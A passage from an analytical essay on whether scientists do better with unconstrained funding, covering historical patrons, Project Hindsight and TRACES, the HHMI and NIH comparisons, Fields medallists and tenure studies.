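But Einstein had been working on gravity for years before he moved to Berlin, and had produced a draft of the theory with the mathematician Marcel Grossmann. The mathematician David Hilbert, who had heard Einstein lecture on it in the summer of 1915, was close to the same equations by that November. The move may have brought general relativity forward by some months, but the theory would probably have appeared without Koppel's money.

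The arrangement was also less secure than a twelve-year promise suggests. A sum fixed in marks lost nearly all its value in the hyperinflation of 1923, when one dollar came to cost more than four trillion marks. Einstein was abroad when Hitler took power in 1933, and he resigned from the Academy that March, shortly after Nazis raided his summer house.

### The Institute for Advanced Study

Einstein's next employer, the Institute for Advanced Study, asked even less of him. Abraham Flexner, an American education reformer, had wanted to found an institute where outstanding scholars could do as they liked. Louis Bamberger and Caroline Fuld, a brother and sister who had just sold their department store, gave $5 million to start it, according to the institute's *Mission & History*.

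Flexner believed everything depended on the people, and spent most of the first years recruiting them. In the Institute for Advanced Study's *Opening Day, October 2, 1933*, the historian Steve Batterson describes an offer of $20,000 a year to the Harvard mathematician George Birkhoff, more than any academic had ever been offered. Birkhoff accepted twice and changed his mind both times. Oswald Veblen left Princeton University for $15,000, a 50% raise. Flexner invited Einstein to name his terms, and Einstein asked for a modest salary but insisted on a job for his Jewish collaborator, Walther Mayer, who could not find one in Germany.

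*The Usefulness of Useless Knowledge* (Flexner, 1939) is the best-known defence of this kind of institution. When a Harvard professor with a stipend from the Institute asked about his duties, Flexner replied, "You have no duties—only opportunities." Flexner argued that Guglielmo Marconi, famous for inventing radio, had added only the last technical detail. He gave the real credit to James Clerk Maxwell and Heinrich Hertz, who had worked out the physics of radio waves with no thought of using them. Flexner admitted that freeing scholars would also free some "harmless cranks" and waste some money, but he thought these losses were tiny compared with the benefits of a science like bacteriology.

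Flexner's examples are weaker than his essay makes them sound, because he picked ones that had turned out well, and several came from people with ordinary university jobs. He also conceded that Pasteur had reached deep theoretical conclusions by working on practical problems such as brewing beer. He refused to defend the Institute by its results, calling it a paradise for scholars who had earned the right to do as they pleased. On that view, it was as much a reward for past work as an investment in future discoveries.

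The physicist Richard Feynman thought the lack of obligations at the Institute for Advanced Study was bad for people. In *The Dignified Professor* (1985), written with Ralph Leighton, he recalls the great minds he saw there in the 1940s, when he was at Princeton. They had a lovely house by the woods and no students to teach. When ideas failed to come, as happens to everyone, they had no other work to make them feel useful, and Feynman believed the resulting guilt made things worse. They also had no experimenters nearby and nobody to ask them naive questions. He said he would never accept a job without teaching, and he turned down a special professorship, split between the Institute and Princeton University, that the Institute had designed to meet his objections.

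Feynman's breakthrough only partly fits his complaint. After the war he was teaching at Cornell and could not do any research. He decided to play with physics for fun, saw someone throw a plate in the cafeteria, and worked out why it wobbled. He credited that game with leading him back to the work on quantum electrodynamics that won him a Nobel prize, though he had started on such problems before the war. The head of his laboratory also helped free him by telling him that Cornell had taken the risk in hiring him and that he should not worry about results, which left him obliged to teach but not to discover anything.

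Feynman gave no names or numbers for the scholars who ran out of ideas, and some of the Institute's people clearly did not. Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen wrote a 1935 paper there on quantum entanglement that later became highly influential. The Institute's own history, quoted by The Well-read Naturalist, lists among its affiliates 33 Nobel laureates and 41 of 56 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. But many affiliates stayed for only a year or so, and the list includes Einstein, who had won his Nobel Prize more than a decade before he arrived. Einstein also spent his last two decades at the Institute searching unsuccessfully for a unified theory of gravity and electromagnetism.

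Flexner had luck that another funder could not plan on. He said the Institute owed Einstein, Hermann Weyl and John von Neumann to Hitler. His exit shows a limit to having no committees, since he left after professors protested that he was making appointments without consulting them. TIME's *Aydelotte for Flexner* reported that Frank Aydelotte succeeded him in 1939.

### The Laboratory of Molecular Biology

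Most of these patrons backed people who had already done something remarkable, but the Medical Research Council (MRC), Britain's public funder of medical research, backed Max Perutz when he had much less to show. In 1937 Perutz, a chemist from Vienna, began using X-rays to study the structure of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in blood. He still had no structure in 1947, when the MRC set up a unit for him and John Kendrew in the Cambridge physics laboratory. He found a way around the main obstacle in 1953 and had a rough structure by 1959.

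That unit became the Laboratory of Molecular Biology, which moved into its own building in 1962. Perutz ran it from then until 1979. The MRC paid for the laboratory as a whole, so its scientists did not have to win a grant for each project. The MRC expected them to do research in a broad field, but did not require particular results by particular dates. Perutz disliked hierarchy and paperwork, and thought a director's main job was to find gifted people and let them work.

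Frederick Sanger is the usual example of what this allowed. Sanger won a Nobel prize in 1958 for finding the order of amino acids in insulin. After Sanger died in 2013, Sydney Brenner, a colleague at the laboratory, argued that a modern committee would have called Sanger unproductive. In Brenner's view, Sanger published little of importance between the insulin work of 1952 and a first paper on sequencing RNA in 1967, and then little more until 1977. The 1977 paper gave biologists a fast way to read DNA, and Sanger won a second Nobel prize for it.

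Brenner slightly overstated the gaps. In 1964 Sanger and Kjeld Marcker discovered the modified amino acid with which bacteria begin their proteins, which was a significant finding. And a scientist with one Nobel prize would probably have kept some support even under a strict system. The quiet years are better evidence of how such a system would treat an unknown scientist with the same gaps, who would have had nothing to show a committee. Perutz was closer to that position in 1947, which makes him the more useful example.

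Cadogan credits the laboratory with 13 Nobel Prizes and calls it an unsurpassed monument to curiosity-driven research. The number seems to count winners rather than prizes, since several of them shared a prize. It also depends on what counts as part of the laboratory, because the MRC unit was still hosted by the physics department when Francis Crick and James Watson found the structure of DNA there in 1953. Crick and Watson were not entirely free, either, since the head of that department had for a time told them to leave DNA to a group in London.

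Even with a stricter count, the record is remarkable, and it includes too many different people to be explained by one lucky choice. Freedom is only one possible cause. The laboratory also had steady money, good equipment and a very new field full of answerable questions, and after its early successes it could attract almost anyone. It gave its members the daily contact with experiments and colleagues that Feynman thought the Institute lacked.

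### Venture Research at BP

In the 1980s Donald Braben, a physicist who had worked in government, tried to recreate such conditions with a budget from the oil company BP. He believed that peer review was fine for most science but shut out the rare ideas that mattered most. He toured universities giving talks instead of advertising, which he thought would attract the wrong people. According to RAND's *Venture Research*, applicants sent at most one page or telephoned, and Braben's team invited about one in ten for long conversations. Researchers were funded for three years at a time. *Book Review*, a post about Braben's book *Scientific Freedom*, adds that they had no reports to write. Renewal depended mainly on whether the work they wanted to do next was still challenging.

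The figures vary by source. RAND gives £20 million and about 30 researchers and small teams. In the interview *Don Braben Scientific Freedom* (2024), Braben speaks of £20 million and about 40 programmes, chosen from 10,000 proposals. *Book Review* gives £30 million and 26 groups, and says Braben judged that 14 of them had made a transformative discovery, meaning one that changes how people think about a subject. Fourteen successes would be a success rate of 54% for 26 groups, 47% for 30 or 35% for 40.

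Braben used a rate of about half to plan a larger programme. Suppose a country starts 12 projects a year, each for three years. Half of them get a second term, and half of those get a third. The number running at any time is

12 × 3 + 6 × 3 + 3 × 3 = 63

At $400,000 a year each, the projects would cost about $25 million a year. After nine years the country would have started 108 projects. Braben expected about 54 to succeed, which would make the program extremely cheap if he is right.

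But Braben chose the researchers, wrote the history and counted the successes. RAND's summary draws on his books, so it is not an independent check. Some items on his list hold up well. Jeff Kimble did pioneer squeezed light, a way of reducing quantum noise that physicists now use to detect gravitational waves, and Martyn Poliakoff became a leading figure in green chemistry. But the list also credits Stan Clough and Tony Horsewill with solving the problem of how the everyday world emerges from quantum physics, and most physicists would not say it has been solved, so an outside panel might have counted fewer than 14 successes.

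Selection is a bigger problem than generous counting. If Braben funded 40 of 10,000 proposals, he chose one in 250, and many of those he chose were established academics who would have done good work anyway. The natural comparison would be with applicants he met and liked but did not fund. In *Venture research and diversity*, Hill also worries about whom the method missed. Three people made the choices after interviews, and Hill could find only two women's names among the 26 researchers credited with the discoveries, both on the same project. Hill considers a small fund of this kind reasonable but thinks Braben overlooks the many ways researchers can already pursue their own ideas.

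In March 1990 Braben learned by phone that BP was closing the unit. The company had decided to concentrate on its core business of oil, and Braben's researchers worked on other subjects. *BP's Robert Horton Oversees Broad Change in Firm's Corporate Culture* (Vielvoye, 1990) reports that BP had recently sold $7 billion of assets and cut its staff from 132,000 to 120,000. Three months after the call, the researchers held a last annual conference, which Braben remembered as a great success.

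University College London started a small successor in 2008. It gave the biochemist Nick Lane £150,000 over three years to study the origin of life, and he later raised more than £5 million elsewhere. By 2020 it had not found a second researcher to fund. Braben considered this normal because he thought the world had produced only about 500 major discoveries in the twentieth century.

### Survivorship bias

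People who collect stories like these usually start from the successes. Suppose patrons support 100 thinkers while 10,000 others of similar ability get no support.

| | Made a great discovery | Did not | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 5 | 95 | 5% |
| Unsupported | 500 | 9,500 | 5% |

Suppose 100 patrons each support one researcher, and five of the researchers do brilliant work that they would have done without support. A historian of patronage will write about those five, because the other 95 left little to write about. A reader who sees only these successes will conclude that patronage works very well, even though it made no difference. This is survivorship bias, the mistake of judging a method only by the cases that succeeded.

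The reader cannot correct for this selection bias without knowing how many people the patrons supported, which the five biographies don't show. If the five came from 50 supported thinkers, the success rate was 10%, twice that of everyone else. If they came from 500, it was 1%, and supported thinkers succeeded much less often than everyone else.

In the table, 500 of the 505 great discoveries came from people without a patron, but only because there were a hundred times as many thinkers without patrons as with them. It would be just as easy to make the opposite mistake and cite this count as proof that patronage is useless.

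The cases above include a few of the missing 95. Oxford's professors had secure incomes and almost no enforced duties, roughly what a modern supporter of unconstrained funding wants to offer, and hardly anyone remembers their names. If the numbers in *Book Review* are right, 12 of Braben's 26 groups made no transformative discovery even by his own count, and the list of achievements leaves them out.

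Patrons have also paid for some of the historical accounts of patronage. Segre describes how Giorgio Vasari, whose *Lives of the Artists* did much to found the history of art, worked for the Medici and inflated their reputation as enlightened patrons. Flexner directed the Institute he praised, and Braben is the main source on Venture Research. Patrons have little reason to publish a full list of disappointments, though this does not make these accounts false.

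Plenty of major work happened without such support. Einstein produced special relativity in 1905 while working as a patent examiner in Bern. He kept that job until 1909, even after becoming a lecturer at the university, according to the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science's *Einstein's Academic Career* (2010). Alfred Russel Wallace paid for his travels by selling the animals he collected, and arrived at the theory of natural selection on one of those trips. In 2013 Yitang Zhang, a little-known calculus lecturer in New Hampshire, proved that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie within a fixed distance of each other.

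Several of these people, however, had the time and security that patrons provide. Einstein's job at the patent office paid a steady salary that did not depend on his ideas about light. Charles Darwin, who reached the same theory as Wallace, had a family fortune and so needed no patron. A fair comparison would be between researchers who had time and security, from any source, and those who did not, but that is harder to look up than who had a patron's pension.

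### What the seven cases establish

Smith, Perutz and Sanger had years in which they owed nobody a particular result, and they used those years well, so secure money with few duties does not always make people idle. These cases are little guide to how often it does, and they cannot separate the effects of freedom from those of stability, because nearly all of these people had both. Smith and Perutz are the most persuasive examples, since their greatest achievements came after the money started and plainly needed a long time. Galileo, Leibniz and Einstein had already proved themselves, and their patrons were partly buying prestige.

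Patrons who want prestige usually find something for the recipient to do. Leibniz had to work in archives, and Galileo had to debate at dinners. Einstein joined an advisory committee of the German Physical Society within a few weeks of arriving in Berlin, and he later became director of the physics institute that Planck and Nernst had planned. Such demands seldom appear in agreements, and recipients may not want to mention them. Private patrons still support a few writers this way, and Jenn remarks in *Notes on Patronage* that personal patronage distorts work in ways that are hard to write about.

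The money or the protection usually failed for reasons that had nothing to do with the research. The Inquisition tried Galileo, the Nazis drove out Einstein, and Leibniz's employer became king of another country. BP changed its strategy when Braben thought his unit was at its peak. A researcher with such a patron worries about the patron's fortunes instead of the next grant review, and has even less control over them. Bamberger and Fuld avoided much of this danger by handing over an endowment at the start, whereas BP kept control of its money and could end ten years of work with a phone call.

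## Studies that trace major discoveries back to their origins

In the 1960s, American agencies took a list of important products, such as missiles or medical treatments, traced each one back to the research behind it, and asked whether that research had aimed at the eventual use. This was more systematic than arguing from famous patrons, who can be chosen to suit the argument. If most of the research had not aimed at the eventual use, a funder who pays only for work with a stated use will miss a lot. The early studies' estimates of the share that had not ranged from 0.3% to about 70%.

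### Project Hindsight

The US Department of Defense spent about $10 billion on science and technology in the two decades after the Second World War and wanted to know what the money had produced. For *Project HINDSIGHT* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969), teams of scientists and engineers examined 20 weapons and other pieces of equipment, including the Polaris and Minuteman missiles, a howitzer, two sea mines and a night-vision scope. They looked for what was new in each compared with its predecessor. Then they asked the designers where each new idea had come from, interviewed the people the designers named, and continued until they reached the originator.

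The teams counted "events", each consisting of a new idea and the work that first tested it. They recorded 710 events, none from before 1945. Research counted as undirected if it did not clearly belong to a larger programme run by an agency with a practical mission. Typically this meant a small project by one or two university scientists. Only 9% of the events were science of any kind, and the rest were technology. Undirected science accounted for 0.3% of the total, or about two events.

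Raymond Isenson, the Army colonel who directed the study, warned readers not to judge the value of science as a whole from these figures. The method could not count Newton's laws or Maxwell's equations, which engineers learn as students, because the previous missile had relied on them too. Isenson also doubted that people who only wanted a smaller, tougher amplifier could have invented the transistor without knowing any quantum physics.

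Two of Hindsight's lesser-known findings are more relevant to researchers' freedom. The scientific advances used in the most weapons, such as information theory and transistors, came mostly from work independent of any particular weapon, but people who knew the design engineers' problems very well had guided that work. The teams also looked at a sample of contributions from outside the circle of recognised experts. In each case, colleagues had disagreed about the approach's merit, and the researcher had left the group and found money elsewhere. Isenson concluded that every field needs several sources of funding, which would help an unpopular researcher even if every funder asked for a plan.

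### TRACES

Hindsight suited the politics of the time. In 1966 President Lyndon Johnson said of basic research that "the time has come to zero in on the targets." Many scientists were unhappy with Hindsight. AIP's *Scientists Assail Hindsight, Agencies Mull Broader Study*, a news item for physicists, reported that federal officials thought the study had little direct relevance to whether basic research in general is useful.

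The National Science Foundation (NSF), which exists largely to fund basic research, commissioned a reply, *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science* (TRACES, 1968). TRACES followed five civilian innovations back to their sources: magnetic ferrites (materials used in early computer memory), the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, and matrix isolation, a way of trapping reactive molecules in a frozen gas. It sorted events into three classes: non-mission research, done to gain understanding without special regard for use; mission-oriented research, done to get information for a particular application; and development, which produced the prototype.

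About 70% of the events were non-mission research, 20% were mission-oriented research and 10% were development. Some dated from the 1850s. The history of ferrites, for example, began with crystal chemistry in 1895 and ended in the early 1950s, when the material was first used commercially, in computer memory. Crystal researchers in 1895 could not have cited that use when applying for funding.

### Why the two studies disagree

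The usual explanation is that Hindsight did not look back far enough. TRACES supplies enough detail to test this. Twenty years before an innovation, 70% of its non-mission events had already happened, but only 38% of its mission-oriented ones. Out of 100 TRACES events, a 20-year limit would therefore keep about

non-mission: 70 × 0.30 = 21

mission-oriented: 20 × 0.62 ≈ 12

development: at most 10

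The non-mission share would fall from 70% to roughly half, and a ten-year limit would still leave it above a third. A time limit therefore lowers the share substantially, but cannot bring it close to 0.3%.

Most of the remaining gap probably comes from what the two studies counted. Hindsight looked for improvements on an existing weapon, which tend to come from engineering. TRACES chose new kinds of product and stopped at the first working version, so it left out the years of engineering that followed. The two studies also defined purpose differently. A physicist's research on magnetism, done out of curiosity but inside a coordinated Army programme, could easily count as directed in Hindsight and as non-mission in TRACES. Both studies also gave each event the same weight, though some mattered far more than others.

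Each study's findings also suited the budget of the agency behind it. Hindsight tested, among other ideas, whether the military could save money by relying on research that NASA and the NSF paid for. It found that defence money had supported, directly or indirectly, 95% of the knowledge used in the military's weapons. TRACES supported the case for the kind of research that the NSF funds. Because so much depends on judgement about categories, this is a reason to be cautious about both headline findings, though it doesn't show that either study was dishonest.

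### Comroe and Dripps

Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps, two medical scientists, worried that governments would apply lessons from weapons development to medicine. In 1976 they published their own study in *Science*. They asked physicians to name the most important recent advances in treating the heart and lungs, and specialists voted for a top ten that included open-heart surgery and drugs for high blood pressure. Comroe and Dripps worked with consultants to list 137 bodies of knowledge that these advances had required. Open-heart surgery needed blood typing, anticoagulants, and an understanding of how organs survive when chilled, among other things. They picked 529 articles as essential from about 4,000.

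They found that 41% of the key articles were not clinically oriented and that 62% reported basic research. The 41% is the better measure of research that did not aim at medicine, though people usually quote the 62%. An article counted as clinically oriented if its author mentioned any interest in a disease, even briefly, and even if the work was on cells in a dish. It counted as basic if the author tried to find the mechanism behind an effect, so a study of why a patient's heart fails could be both. Since only 41% of the articles were not clinically oriented, at least a fifth of all the articles must have been both.

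Even that number is uncertain. Grant, Green and Mason (2003), in *From Bedside to Bench*, tried to repeat the study for the intensive care of newborn babies and gave up, because Comroe and Dripps had not explained how they chose their experts or settled disagreements. On 42 of the topics, outside reviewers had picked an average of 8.4 key articles, while Comroe and Dripps had picked 6.7. It was also unclear where to stop tracing a discovery's origins. Clinicians had known for some time that steroids given before a premature birth help the baby's lungs to mature, but the practice spread widely only after somebody combined the results of earlier trials. The statistical method for combining trials, which had nothing to do with lungs, was therefore arguably essential too.

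Grant and colleagues used citations instead. They began with recent papers on five advances in newborn care, collected everything those papers cited, kept the most cited 5%, and repeated the process until they had four generations of papers. Between 2% and 21% of the research was basic, depending on the advance. They warned against reading too much into these figures, and one good reason for caution is that four generations reached back only about 17 years, less than the 20-year limit that would have removed most of the non-mission research from TRACES.

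| Study | Starting point | How far back | Research without a practical aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Hindsight | 20 military systems | To 1945 | 0.3% undirected science |
| TRACES | 5 civilian innovations | To the 1850s | About 70% non-mission |
| Comroe and Dripps | 10 advances in heart and lung medicine | No fixed limit | 41% not clinical (62% basic) |
| Grant and colleagues | 5 advances in newborn care | About 17 years | 2–21% basic |

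### Patents and grants in bulk

Researchers can now use computers to trace such links without relying on anyone's opinion of what was essential. In *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (2019), Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin, Danielle Li and Bhaven Sampat linked NIH grants to the papers that acknowledged them, and those papers to the company patents that cited them. Most NIH institutes are responsible for particular diseases or organs, so the institute that awarded a grant roughly indicates its purpose. About half of the patents that resulted from the funding concerned a different disease from the one it was meant for.

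This is much better evidence than the older studies offer. It covers a very large number of grants, and quirks in the NIH's rules gave some research areas more money than others for reasons unrelated to their promise. This allowed the economists to estimate that every $10 million led to about 2.7 extra patents. But a patent is far from a major discovery, and it may cite research that contributed little to it.

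The half that was applied to a different disease also came largely from scientists on ordinary NIH grants. They had described a project and won approval for it, and somebody else later found another use for the results, so research can have unforeseen uses even when the researcher's funding is constrained.

Grant applications can also contain unusual ideas. Zhuang and Acuna (2019), in *The effect of novelty on the future impact of scientific grants*, scored the summaries of about 170,000 NSF and NIH grants by how much their topics differed from those of grants in the previous two years. For the NSF, their model predicts 29 citations for a paper from a completely conventional grant and 76 for one from a completely novel grant. For the NIH, it predicts 40 and 56. The figures for these extremes are extrapolations, and better scientists may propose more unusual work. The score also misses discoveries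 that nobody proposed and ideas that never won a grant. Still, the grant summaries already showed some of the novelty associated with later citations.

### Three meanings of "unplanned"

People who say that great discoveries are unplanned may mean any of three things.

The findings of these studies may mean that nobody foresaw how the research would be used. Examples include the crystal chemistry behind ferrites and the research behind the NIH patents, which was funded largely by ordinary project grants.

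They may mean that the finding was an accident. Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson were trying to reduce the noise in a radio antenna at Bell Labs, the telephone company's research laboratory, when they found radiation left over from the Big Bang. They had a goal, as did Columbus, who was looking for a route to Asia, and the biblical Saul, who was looking for lost donkeys. Loeb uses all three stories to argue for research without set goals. But each of these people needed permission to follow up a surprise, which a project grant with flexible terms could have given them.

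Or they may mean that the researcher had no set goal. Only this meaning directly supports unconstrained funding, but tracing studies provide the least evidence for it. The non-mission category in TRACES comes closest to this meaning, but a scientist who wants to understand crystals may still have a detailed plan and a supervisor who enforces it. Loeb credits the freedom at Bell Labs for the transistor, but it came from a group whose leaders hoped to replace the vacuum tube. The transistor also relied on quantum physics that other people had worked out with no such aim, so either side can use it as an example.

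Discoveries that involved an accident are easier to count than those made without a goal, though the count depends on what is included. *Serendipity in Anticancer Drug Discovery* (Hargrave-Thomas, Yu and Reynisson, 2012) examined 1,437 drugs in use and found that chance had played a part in discovering 84 of them, or 5.8%. Of these, 31 followed an incident in a laboratory and 53 came from observing patients. Another 263 drugs were chemical relatives of those 84. Including them raises the share to 24%, though chemists presumably made most of the relatives on purpose.

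*Serendipity in Science* (2023), by Nahm, Murciano-Goroff and colleagues, looked at chance encounters with information instead of chance discoveries. It used a change in how university libraries shelved their journals, which exposed scientists to unfamiliar work they had not looked for. Scientists with a record of drawing on varied sources then published more innovative papers, while those with deep experience in one area changed little. If that is right, universities can encourage some kinds of luck without changing anyone's funding.

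### Shares of successes and rates of success

None of the shares above is a success rate, because these studies start from things that worked and so have survivorship bias. Isenson acknowledged that Hindsight considered only research whose results the military was known to have used. The same share is also compatible with very different returns. If 70 of 100 key events came from non-mission research, and a country spent $1 billion on research of all kinds, the return on non-mission research would depend on how much of the $1 billion went to it.

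| Spent on non-mission research | Events per $100 million, non-mission | Events per $100 million, other research |
|---|---|---|
| $200 million | 35 | 3.75 |
| $700 million | 10 | 10 |
| $900 million | 7.8 | 30 |

Non-mission research produced 70% of the events in both the first and last rows, but it is good value for money in the first and a poor investment in the last.

The solution is to start from the grants and work forwards, so that the failures are counted too. *The Applied Value of Public Investments in Biomedical Research* (Li, Azoulay and Sampat, 2017) did this with 27 years of NIH grants. About 10% of the grants led directly to a patent, and about 30% produced papers that patents later cited. Basic and applied grants showed no systematic difference in how likely they were to produce such papers, so at least by this measure, funding research without an obvious use was no less productive.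 But the study compared two kinds of subject matter, mostly funded under the same sort of grant, so it doesn't show whether scientists in either group would have done better with fewer conditions.

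## Comparisons of freely funded scientists with similar colleagues

Azoulay and colleagues compared HHMI investigators with similar biologists funded by NIH grants, in the best-known test of whether scientists do better when their funding has fewer conditions.

### Hughes investigators and NIH grantees

HHMI was more forgiving of early failure than the NIH and let its investigators change subject without asking anyone, while NIH grantees had described their work in advance. But HHMI kept only investigators who eventually did well. These terms are close to the contract Manso's model recommends for exploration, which is why the economists chose this comparison. HHMI investigators stayed at their universities and could also hold NIH grants, so the study compares scientists who had HHMI money with those who did not.

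The economists followed the work of 73 HHMI scientists, appointed between 1993 and 1995, through 2006. HHMI picks people who are already doing well, so comparing them with ordinary NIH grantees would have been unfair. The main comparison group was instead 393 biologists who had won prestigious early-career prizes, such as the Pew Scholarship, and then relied on NIH grants. A smaller comparison group of 92 held the NIH's MERIT award, which lets established scientists keep a grant for up to ten years without a full competition midway.

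MIT News reported in 2009 that the HHMI investigators had produced twice as many papers in the top 5% by citations as the prize winners, and three times as many in the top 1%. These seem to be raw totals, not adjusted for the investigators' average lead over the prize winners before they were appointed.

The economists made that allowance in two steps. They used each scientist's record before 1993–1995 to estimate *p*, the probability that someone with such a record would become an HHMI investigator. Then they gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled investigators. In the usual version of this method,

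weight of a comparison scientist = *p* ÷ (1 − *p*)

so a prize winner with a 50% chance of appointment counts as one person, and a prize winner with a 10% chance counts as about a ninth of a person. The other step was to compare changes instead of levels:

effect = (HHMI after − HHMI before) − (comparison after − comparison before)

If HHMI investigators had always written two more papers a year than the comparison group, this subtraction would remove the difference.

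After these adjustments, HHMI investigators published 39% more papers than the prize winners and 96% more papers in the top 1%. Without the adjustments, they published three times as many papers in the top 1%, which suggests that roughly half of the raw gap came from differences that existed before the appointment. The remaining effect is still very large by the standards of research policy.

More papers alone do not explain it. If output rises by 39% and top papers rise by 96%, then the share of papers that reach the top 1% rises by

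1.96 ÷ 1.39 ≈ 1.41

or about 41%. HHMI investigators wrote more, and a larger fraction of what they wrote was extremely influential.

HHMI investigators also published 35% more flops than the prize winners did. Azoulay and colleagues defined a flop as a paper that did worse, relative to others of the same age, than the scientist's least-cited paper from before the appointment. The figure is weak evidence of risk-taking, although Azoulay and colleagues read it as a sign of riskier work and other people often quote it that way. The same division gives 1.35 ÷ 1.39 ≈ 0.97, so flops were about the same share of the investigators' papers as before, and scientists who wrote more papers of every kind would also produce more flops. The figure is some evidence against the idea that HHMI made everyone better across the board.

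The evidence on subject matter is more direct. HHMI investigators introduced about 10% more variety in the keywords describing their papers than the prize winners did, and a wider range of journals cited their work. The economists conceded that keywords are an imperfect measure of originality. A biologist can pick up a fashionable term without having a new idea, and a larger laboratory will probably use more terms.

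### What the comparison cannot remove

Weighting can only balance what is in the data. HHMI panel members also read the nominations, knew the candidates' fields and may have heard about unpublished results. Suppose the panel knew that a candidate in 1994 had a major unpublished result. That scientist's citations would have risen in the following years with or without HHMI, but the rise would appear in the study as an effect of HHMI funding. Subtracting the earlier record would not fix this, because the panel would have chosen the scientist partly because it expected later work to surpass that record.

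Azoulay and colleagues answer that if the panel had only picked rising stars, the scientists it chose should not have produced more flops. That argument would be much stronger if the number of flops had grown faster than total output.

Prestige could also inflate the results, since biologists may cite a paper more readily when an HHMI investigator wrote it. In *Matthew: Effect or Fable?* (2014), Azoulay, Toby Stuart and Yanbo Wang tested this with papers that investigators had published before their appointments. HHMI could not have improved those papers, so any extra citations had to come from the new status. The boost was small and soon faded, so this effect explains little of the 96%, although prestige may have helped in other ways, such as by attracting better students. An average of 1.13 trainees per HHMI investigator went on to win early-career prizes, compared with 0.24 for the NIH-funded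 group, either because HHMI laboratories trained people better or because the best young biologists wanted to work in them.

Money is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. HHMI investigators had more of it, so they could hire more people and run more experiments, which could easily account for a 39% rise in output. It could also account for some of the rise in the share of top papers, if the extra people were very good or the extra experiments made each paper more convincing. Nobody in the study had HHMI's freedom with an NIH-sized budget, or the reverse.

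Ordinary grants are not much help in separating the effect of more money from the effect of more time. Myers and Tham looked at about 222,000 grants to large American universities and found that a grant one year longer was worth, on average, about $500,000 more in total. Fewer than 1.5% of the grants both ran for more than six years and paid less than $1 million. For the same reason, Myers and Tham doubt that anyone can attribute the HHMI result to a particular feature of the programme. HHMI was more confident, and said when it lengthened its terms from five years to seven that stable support lets researchers take more risk.

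The MERIT comparison comes closest to separating the effect of freedom from that of stable funding, because MERIT scientists had long-term funding but for a described project. In the raw totals, the HHMI group produced about as many top 5% papers as the MERIT group and 50% more top 1% papers. HHMI's lead over the prize winners was far larger. One reading is that much of HHMI's advantage comes from long-term support, which MERIT also provides, and that freedom increases only the number of top 1% papers. But MERIT scientists were usually older and more established, and the NIH had picked them for strong records, so HHMI's lead over them could just as well be smaller because they were better scientists than the prize winners to begin with.

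Azoulay told MIT News that the paper did not imply the NIH should turn into HHMI. Science also needs people to refine earlier breakthroughs, and shorter, narrower grants may suit that work. Azoulay considered how much of each kind of work to fund an open question.

### Mathematicians after the Fields Medal

Mathematicians need little equipment, so their careers can show what freedom does without a large research budget. Every four years, the Fields Medal goes to two to four mathematicians who are under 40 or just turning 40. It comes with only about $15,000, but the winners no longer have to prove themselves. *Prizes and Productivity* (Borjas and Doran, 2013) examines what they did after winning.

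It was hard to find mathematicians good enough to compare with Fields medallists. Borjas and Doran started with winners of six other major mathematics prizes who had never won the Fields Medal. They kept the 43 whose early work had attracted the most citations per year, and compared these contenders with 47 medallists. Luck had a lot to do with who won the medal. Oded Schramm, for example, missed the age limit for the 2002 medal by about three weeks, and according to the *New York Times* he would almost certainly have won one otherwise.

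Medallists and contenders both published three or four papers a year until the medal. Afterwards the medallists fell behind by about 1.4 papers a year, or 24% by another estimate. They also became less likely to have what the study calls a "home run", a year in which a mathematician's papers average enough citations to rank in the top 0.5% of the profession. Their chance of one fell by 15.6 percentage points relative to the contenders, while their chance of writing only papers that nobody cited rose by 5.3 points.

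They also wandered. Before the medal, about 5% of the papers in each group were far from the author's usual subjects. Afterwards the figure rose to 10% for the contenders and 25% for the medallists. Moving to a distant subject costs time, about 0.2 years of extra preparation per paper, and Borjas and Doran used this to estimate how much of the decline it explains. The medal raised the share of papers in unfamiliar fields by about 15 percentage points, and the mathematicians had been writing about four papers a year:

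extra papers in unfamiliar fields: 0.15 × 4 = 0.6 a year

time spent preparing for them: 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 years

So the medallists lost about 12% of each year to learning new subjects, which accounts for half of the 24% fall. The other half could be due to leisure, or to the invitations and committees that come with fame. The data don't show which, but only leisure would support Adam Smith's view of endowed professors.

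Some contenders qualified by winning the Abel or Wolf Prize, which usually come late in life. A mathematician who did great work after 40 was more likely to win one, so the comparison group might contain too many people with strong later careers. When Borjas and Doran dropped everyone who had won either prize, the results were similar.

A more serious problem is that Borjas and Doran's citation data came from the American Mathematical Society and covered a limited set of mainly mathematical journals. If a medallist moved into biology or computer vision, the data would miss many of the citations from biologists or engineers. The study therefore probably undercounts the impact of the work that the medal encouraged. Borjas and Doran name three mathematicians in their sample who did extraordinary pure mathematics and then brought mathematics to a distant applied subject: René Thom with catastrophe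 theory, David Mumford with computer vision, and Stephen Smale, who went from topology to oscillators and helped found chaos theory. All three made these moves after winning the medal. Three cases are too few to show that the medal caused such moves, but a funder hoping for rare, surprising ideas would care about them more than about the average number of papers.

Prizes may have different effects in different fields. Borjas and Doran cite a 2013 study which found that winners of the John Bates Clark Medal, a prize for younger economists in the United States, became more productive afterwards. They suspect that economists can see which colleagues have promising research under way and give the medal to one of them, whereas nobody can tell in advance whether a mathematician's unfinished proof will work. If so, the rise in the economists' productivity is mostly a selection effect.

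### Professors after tenure

Tenure provides security on a much larger scale, to thousands of people who are good but mostly not geniuses. *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) followed 12,611 American academics in 15 disciplines who received tenure between 2012 and 2015, from five years before the promotion to five years after.

The researchers' publication rate climbed steeply until about the year before tenure. After that, output declined in mathematics, economics, business, sociology and political science. In the ten other disciplines, including biology, chemistry and physics, it stayed close to its peak, and most researchers published more per year than they had before tenure. Very few people in any field stopped publishing.

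In Physics World's *Tenured scientists in the US slow down and produce less impactful work*, Giorgio Tripodi suggests that teams and steady grant money keep laboratories productive. The pressure to keep that money coming may also explain it. Tenure protects a biologist's salary but not the laboratory, so the biologist still has to win grants and publish enough to renew them, while a tenured mathematician needs little outside support. Output fell most in the fields where tenure removes most of the pressure, as Holmström's model of slack would predict. But mathematicians and sociologists may also have spent the time on slower, harder work, or on teaching and administration, which the study did not measure.

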